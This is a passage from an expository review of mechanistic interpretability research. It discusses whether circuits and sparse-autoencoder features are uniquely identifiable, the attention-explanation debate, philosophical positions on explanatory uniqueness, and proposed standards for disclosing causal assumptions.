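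Running a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore pass a test because of connections outside it, which makes it harder to tell different circuits apart.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. In an arithmetic example from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit for problems with three numbers also handled problems with two, but the two-number circuit didn't handle three. The longer problems may need extra steps, in which case the circuits partly share a mechanism. But a larger circuit can also transfer better simply because it includes more of the network. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, while circuits for more common words were right 71.7% of the time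 on rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to circuit size.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

Transfer tests compare what circuits do but don't define when two mechanisms are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" could count as the same interpretation of XOR, since swapping the labels turns any implementation of one into an implementation of the other.

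Nobody can check every possible network, so the paper proposes an approximate test for two models. The test uses variants of each model, made by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the mechanism. It measures how often a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, based on how well a linear function can convert one set into the other. The score is 1 if the model's own variant is closer only half the time, which means the models are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

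The researchers tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. They trained 100 variants of each. Scores were high between variants of the same algorithm but averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

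The method can therefore detect a shared algorithm even when nobody has described it. But similar activations may include information the models don't use, and the test doesn't check how later layers use the activations. The test also depends on having the right circuit. If the circuit leaves out a backup component, changing the supposedly irrelevant parts could change the mechanism itself.

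## Whether tests can fix one set of features

Circuit searches start with a fixed set of components, usually neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. When the components are SAE features, researchers also have to choose which set of features to use, because two SAEs can divide the same activations in different ways. Experiments on the network can test a claim about any of these features, but they may not show which SAE's features are the right ones.

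### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a layer has only three possible activations: (1, 0) on French text, (0, 1) on legal text and (1, 1) on French legal text. One dictionary has two features, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). A larger dictionary adds a third, c = (1, 1).

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on (1, 0) | a | a |
| Features active on (0, 1) | b | b |
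| Features active on (1, 1) | a and b | c |
| Active features in total | 4 | 3 |
| Removing a from (1, 1) gives | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so replacing the activations with either reconstruction leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But ablating feature a gives different results. With the smaller dictionary, it changes (1, 1) to (0, 1), and later layers treat the text as legal but not French. With the larger one, feature a isn't active on French legal text, so ablating it has no effect.

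Both results are true of the network. They differ because "removing a" means a different edit in each dictionary, and neither result is evidence of which dictionary the network uses.

More experiments of this kind wouldn't help. Each one sets the activation to some vector and records the output. A researcher who tried every possible vector would know exactly what the later layers do, but could still describe it using either dictionary. For example, if a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), it is active only on (1, 1), and the researcher could say that it detects c or that it detects a and b together. Interventions establish what the network does under each edit, but choosing the units to describe it with takes a further principle. The problem remains even if every direction affects the output, so it doesn't depend on null spaces like those proposed for steering vectors.

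*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Several principles might identify such a set.

### Neurons as the natural units

The architecture favours neurons over other directions in activation space. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations just before that step would change the output. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, a few changes leave the output the same, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

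*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) concerns whether a network's outputs determine its weights, apart from harmless changes like these. It warns against confusing uniqueness among all possible weights with uniqueness among weights that meet some technical condition, since weights that don't meet the condition might compute the same function. Even uniqueness among all possible weights does little to settle which features a network has, because researchers already have the weights and can still disagree about the features.

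The residual stream has no natural axes of this kind. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different random starting points. An SAE trained on one model's residual stream reconstructed another's worse than a constant prediction would, but after a single rotation of the activations it did almost as well as on its own model. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the individual coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for units.

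Treating neurons as the features gives a unique set, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one function. Some neurons are active on unrelated phrases, and a network can spread one variable over several neurons, as in the "p and q" example. Cammarata's view that most neurons are understandable may still be right, but the evidence has to come from studying the neurons, since the fact that the architecture singles them out isn't enough to show it.

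### What sparsity selects

An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary in the example, because it needs three active features instead of four. If the researcher limits the dictionary to two features, a and b become the best choice. If activations can also be negative, as in some SAEs, a and c do equally well, since b = c − a. Sparsity therefore determines one set of features only after the researcher has made other choices, including the size of the dictionary and whether activations can be negative.

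Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for each object. A dictionary with nine features, such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per object. It is sparser but contains no new information about colour or shape.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar feature. Adding other features increased the error because they duplicated what was already there, so they had to replace existing features instead. Some of these resembled several features of the smaller SAE, as "blue square"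 resembles both "blue" and "square".

A second SAE, trained on the dictionary vectors of a large one, broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

Comparing SAEs of different sizes gives good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The evidence that large SAEs' latents aren't atomic is weaker, because the second SAE has its own sparsity setting and size, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. The Einstein vector may be roughly a sum of other vectors even if the network never uses those vectors separately.

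Even in artificial data, it can be unclear which features are the true ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) generated data in which one of two x features always occurred with one of two y features. The SAEs mostly learned directions for the pairs instead of the individual features. Commenters pointed out that the activations contained no evidence of the original axes, which existed only in the program that generated the data. The penalty on total activation is also lower for the pairs. To represent the point (1, 1), two features along the axes need a total activation of 2, while one unit-length feature along the diagonal needs only √2, or about 1.41. Anders agreed that in the simplest dataset the pairs were the actual features.

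### The shortest description

Sparsity measures only how many features are active, so a new feature adds no penalty until it is active. *Description length* also includes the bits needed to store the dictionary. Suppose each dictionary vector takes 100 bits to store and each active feature takes 10 bits to record. Adding c uses 100 bits and saves 10 every time French legal text occurs, so the total description is shorter with the larger dictionary if such text occurs more than ten times.

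This prevents an SAE from adding a feature for every rare combination, and it gives a reason to prefer one dictionary size over another. But the answer then depends on the data and the costs. If the same network is run on a collection with more French contracts, c may become worth adding, although nothing in the network has changed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats short descriptions as essential to interpretability but leaves open what kind of description should be short.

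### Whether training runs agree

If a set of features belongs to the network, SAEs that start from different random weights should all find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

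When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only 30% of features were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Features that weren't shared tended to have worse explanations, but some had good ones. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, while its nearest partner in the other SAE was active on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken as a full list of the features a model uses.

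Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs, an older design, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

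| SAE, with about 60 active features | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

Of the SAEs tested, the most stable reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training increased stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

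An SAE can give a good reconstruction before its features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full SAE, but shared only 2.2% of its features by Paulo and Belrose's definition. With 50 million tokens, it shared 28.9%. The paper also proves that the features will eventually agree as the data grows, under conditions that include the best possible SAE being unique. More data therefore can't make up for a training objective with several equally good solutions.

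SAEs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Reusing the same random seed, for example, would make two runs identical. Paulo and Belrose suspect that something like this increased agreement in an earlier study of Gemma, where all the SAEs had the same seed. The same problem may have affected Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. In two of their three published examples, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

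Adding a preference to training can have a similar effect. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among the features that remained in use, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at the setting they examined most closely, the number of features in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699, and they suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary. Steering also succeeded about twice as often, so the surviving features may be better for some purposes, but the preference for small weights is not based on a fact about Pythia.

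Agreement between runs is therefore a useful check, but it can't establish the right features by itself. It does detect one failure that automated explanations miss: stability collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature that fails to reappear in another SAE may have come from noise, or the two SAEs may be describing the same part of activation space with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility by taking the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE and measuring how well they accounted for the unstable features in another. The directions accounted for those features almost as well as for the unstable features in the original SAE.

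An artificial dataset shows how this can happen. It had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of them in a single plane. Over repeated runs, the SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of vectors can cover a plane, and each run found a different set. The plane is then identifiable as a whole, but not the individual features in it.

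Some properties may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if it doesn't split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The circular arrangement of the days of the week is an example. Different SAEs might approximate the circle with different directions, and none would be more correct than the others.

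In GPT-2, though, the shared region is far less specific than a plane or a circle. The unstable features have an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. We learn little about what a feature does from knowing that it lies in such a large region. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

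The unstable features also seem to matter less to the model. Removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even with four times as many removed to allow for their being active less often. Explanations of unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, compared with 11% for stable features). An SAE's most important features may therefore be more reproducible than the overall percentages suggest.

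### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures the incoming activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to meet four criteria:

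- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each is as simple as possible.

These criteria can decide between the two dictionaries. Suppose the next layer copies both coordinates. One part of its weights can copy the first coordinate and another the second. A third part, for c, would have to be removable on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would have to output zero on both. A matrix that does this also outputs zero on their sum, (1, 1), so the third part would do nothing. For this layer, a and b are the right units. If the layer instead feeds the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), the weights into that neuron matter only on (1, 1), and the criteria favour a unit for c. Under these criteria, the choice depends on what the network does with the activations, which an SAE's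 reconstruction error does not measure.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. To test the third criterion, they searched for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded ones. The removals changed the model's outputs by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The decomposition is therefore far from fully meeting the criterion, although the researchers doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

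The results also varied between runs. Vectors from one run had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to their closest match in another, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output reached 0.81, but those trained to preserve the model's final output, which is closer to how parameter decomposition works, reached 0.44. Part of the difference therefore comes from what the method is trained to preserve. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be a range of equally good decompositions. Since their decomposition doesn't yet meet its own criteria, the disagreement between runs could also come from imperfect training.

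Smaller targets have given more consistent results. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the parts of the same model that complete two Python prompts, one about the numpy library and one about pandas. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both prompts together, 69 had a close match when the researchers decomposed the model for each prompt separately (18 only for numpy, 19 only for pandas and 32 for both). This shows that the parts don't depend much on which of the two targets the researcher chooses, but a consistent method could still be one of several that would work.

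### When sparse coding guarantees recovery

Under some conditions, mathematicians can prove that the features are unique. Suppose each activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z has at most k non-zero entries. If two codes, z and z′, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. The code is therefore unique if every set of up to 2k features is linearly independent, meaning that no feature in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The larger dictionary fails this test for k = 2, because a + b − c = 0. Two SAEs could both learn a, b and c, but one could represent French legal text with c and the other with a and b.

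Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general result of this kind: even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. They then prove that both the dictionary and the codes will be nearly the same in every run, apart from order and sign, under these conditions:

- The SAE reconstructs the activations almost exactly.
- Features that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, are close to perpendicular.
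- Features occur in varied combinations. Any feature can be the only one that two inputs have in common, and any two features sometimes occur apart.
- Their strengths vary enough within each combination.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives another guarantee, which also requires few active features and nearly perpendicular directions but doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. The theorems, too, depend on a rule for choosing between dictionaries. This one identifies the smallest sufficient set of features, which in the example is a and b, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty favours a, b and c.

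The condition on combinations is hard to satisfy in language. If a feature for French legal text is active only when a feature for French is also active, no two inputs can have only the legal text feature in common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that SAEs recover features fully only when very few are active at once. Otherwise, some features shrink or disappear, and a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

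The condition on directions is doubtful too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that strong similarity between features is probably unavoidable in language models. As an alternative, it describes fine-tuning the language model together with the SAE and forcing the features to be perpendicular. This makes the features identifiable, but they are features of the altered model, and the original may have worked differently.

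Nelson and colleagues tested how much of the gap better SAEs could close. The first number in each cell is the average similarity of matched features between runs, and the second is how much the sets of features active on the same input overlapped. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 |
| Allows negative activations | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 |
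| Also adds a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 |

The design that solved the artificial problem almost perfectly was slightly less stable than the standard one on a real model, Pythia, although it had the lowest reconstruction error of all. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the difficulty of training the design. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations aren't sums of a few independent features, in which case better training wouldn't fix the problem. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

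### Recovery from controlled changes

*Causal representation learning* uses changes in the data to recover the variables behind it. Joshi and colleagues explain that this usually requires data collected under several interventions on those variables. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses pairs of texts that differ in a few properties. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the properties that vary, but not their order or scale.

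Suppose changing a review from negative to positive moves the activation by (1, 0), and changing its topic from food to film moves it by (0, 1). Pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment, together with pairs that differ only in topic, reveal both directions. But if every positive review is about film and every negative one is about food, going from a negative review to a positive one always moves the activation by (1, 1), and no method can separate sentiment from topic. The features a method recovers therefore depend on the changes that the researcher can produce or find, as Joshi and colleagues stress.

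This condition is realistic for properties such as tense, which a researcher can change in a sentence without changing much else. But translating a contract from English into French changes the words, the grammar and often the legal concepts, and a computer can't check a list of everything that changed inside the model. Nobody can write such pairs for properties that have no name yet, the kind SAEs are supposed to discover. The guarantee also doesn't show that later layers use the recovered properties separately.

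## Whether a faithful explanation has to be unique

When several circuits or dictionaries pass the same tests, some researchers conclude that the tests haven't established any of them, while others see no problem. A similar disagreement arose in 2019 over attention weights in text classifiers.

### The attention dispute

The models were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector hₜ for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum Σαₜhₜ. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

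In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice by changing the weights. One model gave a film review a 1% chance of being positive, and its heat map highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time". They searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged, and found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They concluded that a heat map can't show which words were responsible. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception because the prediction depended on a few words in the patient's record, and moving attention away from those words changed it.

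Alternative attention weights that give the same output are easy to find. If three words have scores of −6, −2 and −4, and the model's logit is their weighted average, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give −4. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so a typical review has about 179 weights that can be adjusted while keeping a single number fixed. For this reason, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) calls the result unsurprising.

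Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the model computes its attention weights from the text, so it might never produce the weights that someone inserts by hand. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't refute the first, because attention provides "an explanation" and not "the explanation".

To address the first objection, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words:

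loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

One of these adversarial models classified film reviews as well as the original, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.905 compared with 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and measured that network's F1 score.

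| Weights given to the simpler network | Film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights are clearly not arbitrary, since they help another network. That shows they are useful, but it doesn't measure whether they are faithful. The original and adversarial models each use their own weights, so the two heat maps describe different networks and aren't rival explanations of the same one.

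Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that demanding a single explanation makes sense when the explanation is supposed to identify what led the model to its answer. They reject that demand when the explanation only needs to be plausible.

The same disagreement has arisen again over circuits and features. Méloux and colleagues treat their thousands of XOR explanations as a problem for current criteria, but acknowledge that someone who wants only prediction and control needn't worry. They interpret the dispute over dormant pathways in the same way, because Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by saying that it still predicts and controls behaviour.

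Some alternative explanations may also be less equivalent than they look. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often claims about a circuit change when the analyst makes different but defensible choices. It also reports a functional test in which the circuits were not interchangeable, which suggests that these changes matter.

### A neuron with several readings

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron causes it to write the masculine "el". In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias.

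Two more readings also fit the training data. The last two columns show people who never appear in it.

| Reading | Male doctor | Female nurse | Female doctor | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "Male" | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| "Doctor or male" | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "Male doctor" | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

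### The mechanism the network really uses

A realist holds that at most one of these readings is correct, and that all four fit the data only because the data are inadequate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism that looks for one true algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, write of "carving neural networks at their joints". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the field seeks falsifiable, causal explanations of a model's internal mechanisms, and *Evaluating Explanations* says that good explanations should uncover these internal structures.

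The best argument for realism is that a network performs a definite computation, which researchers can record in full and intervene in. If two explanations predict different activations for the same sentence, at least one of them is wrong about that sentence. This argument works for the translation neuron, because testing it on two sentences, one about a female doctor and one about a male nurse, would single out one of the four readings.

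A network may also have several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, like GPT-2's name movers and their backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. Researchers need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination, and tighter limits on which explanations they consider to deal with underspecification. A realist can accept overdetermination because the true explanation would include all of the mechanisms.

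Realists have more difficulty when two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well. One option is to choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter causal criteria, requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

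### Prediction and control

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about the network. In effect, its error is

error = average over questions of D(explanation's answer, network's answer)

where D measures how far apart the answers are. If the questions concern only sentences like those in the training data, all four readings of the translation neuron have zero error. Now suppose that 5% of the questions ask whether the neuron is active on a female doctor, and it isn't. If a wrong answer counts as 1, the "doctor" reading has an error of 5%, while the "male" reading still has none.

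The choice between readings therefore matters only for some purposes. Someone checking for bias needs to know what the neuron represents, but someone who only wants to stop the model writing "el" in sentences like those in the training data can switch the neuron off without knowing.

Nanda and colleagues hold a version of this position, advising researchers to pick measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed at the task but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed.

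A pragmatist can respond by adding female doctors to the test, but only after recognizing that they should be included. The pragmatic standard works well when researchers know how they will use an explanation, but less well when they want it to reveal problems nobody has anticipated.

Realism and pragmatism are also compatible to some extent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of real mechanisms, but say that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. For example, guaranteeing performance requires a more detailed explanation than making a crude intervention.

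### Several explanations at once

Pluralists reject the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. A neuron's firing can be a basic step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. If neural networks can also be explained at several levels, a larger SAE that splits one feature into several hasn't necessarily failed. Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

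Pluralism is persuasive when the explanations answer different questions. "The neuron represents male" and "the neuron raises the score of 'el'" can both be true, because the first is about what the neuron responds to and the second is about its effect. But "doctor" and "male" answer the same question and give opposite predictions for a female doctor, so pluralism gives no reason to accept both.

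Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations with different goals or levels of detail can coexist, so they kept both the goal and the method of simplification fixed in their study. Differences in these therefore cannot account for any real conflicts among their XOR explanations.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal component that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. The translation example has one vehicle and several possible contents. When two SAEs divide the same activations differently, it is also unclear which components are the vehicles, and better test sentences may not settle that.

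### What all valid explanations share

The fourth position is to trust only what all the remaining explanations agree on. Joshi and colleagues understand identifiability this way. They compare the problem to meeting speakers of an unknown language, whose word for "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical.

Under all four readings, the translation neuron is active on male doctors and inactive on female nurses. A careful researcher would claim only that. If the neuron were also active on a female doctor, that would rule out "male" and "male doctor" and leave "doctor" and "doctor or male". The researcher could then say that being a doctor is enough to activate the neuron. A test on a male nurse would decide between the last two readings.

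This approach avoids claims that go beyond the evidence, and it shows which test to run next. But the part the explanations agree on may not include what people want to know. Until researchers run the new tests, they can't use this approach to tell whether the model is biased.

The result also depends on which explanations the researcher considers. Someone who considers only "doctor" and "doctor or male" would conclude, without any test, that the neuron is active on female doctors, because both explanations predict it. But if the set of explanations is broad enough to allow any alignment map, almost any algorithm fits, and those that fit have little in common.

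Explanations may also agree on the algorithm even when they differ on the components. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. In such cases, the evidence would support the algorithm better than any list of components.

### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory if a rival theory fits it equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, velocity v and momentum p, these are:

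| | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quantity | L = ½mv² − ½kx² | H = p²/2m + ½kx² |
| Rule for the motion | d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x | dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x |
| Result | m dv/dt = −kx | dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx, so m dv/dt = −kx |

Méloux and colleagues say that the two formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If physicists can accept both, perhaps interpretability researchers can accept more than one explanation of the same network behavior.

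The comparison with mechanics fits only some cases. For ordinary mechanical systems, p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L convert the Lagrangian formulation into the Hamiltonian one, so no experiment could favour either. XOR formulas that differ only in how they label the intermediate values are similar, but one new sentence can distinguish the "doctor" explanation from the "male" one.

Researchers can also set a network's internal activations directly, which should settle more disputes than observing its outputs. But a dispute may persist even when a decisive test exists, because finding the test may be impractical. Méloux and colleagues cite work showing that many questions about a network's internals are computationally hard.

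A faithful explanation doesn't have to be unique if the alternatives restate it in other terms or answer different questions. But if an alternative predicts different activations or outputs, the two can't both be fully faithful. Until someone tests the predictions on which they differ, the evidence supports only the claims they share.

### Stating the assumptions

Several recent papers propose standards for making such claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification". A successful patch, for example, shows that the output changed. Concluding that the patched component is the mechanism requires assuming that the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway. They want papers that make causal claims to:

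1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a separate, numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain what would change if the assumptions were false.

A researcher who concluded that the translation neuron represents "doctor" would have to list the assumption that profession and gender vary separately in the data. Checking the data would immediately show that they don't.

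Lin and Liu also checked how often papers already do this. None of the ten they examined had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is.

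Some of their judgements are also debatable. They record no test that could have falsified Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues' own worst-case search for missing components produced evidence against it. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

For a larger audit of 30 papers, two people coded each paper from its abstract and basic details such as title and venue. Lin and Liu emphasise that none had a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract wouldn't normally show whether the paper has one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

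### Standards for inference and review

Hu and colleagues focus on the reasoning that leads from an experiment to a claim about a mechanism. They begin by asking how far the result depends on the method of measurement, and then set out five principles:

1. Treat the choice of component as a hypothesis, since the computation may be organised at another level.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses.
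3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.
4. Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of component.

They illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice. Both halves of a brain area are active while a mouse prepares to move. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either half can sustain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing one half alone couldn't have shown. Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit the principles as evidence accumulates, and warn against using them as a fixed checklist.

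Lee and colleagues propose that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say that both readings of the translation neuron can be reproducible, so only their predictions for new inputs can decide between them. In their view, none of four common families of methods meets all three requirements. For instance, they rate SAEs as not reproducible, and probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. These ratings apply to whole families, and individual studies may do better or worse.

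In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and use them to develop shared guidelines. It would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that rely on it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need many active users to work.

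### Whether formal requirements are premature

One objection is that the field is too young for formal standards. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before researchers have tested and refined it. They answer that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision. Lin and Liu say their proposal doesn't impose any particular theory of causation and only requires researchers to state assumptions their experiments already depend on.

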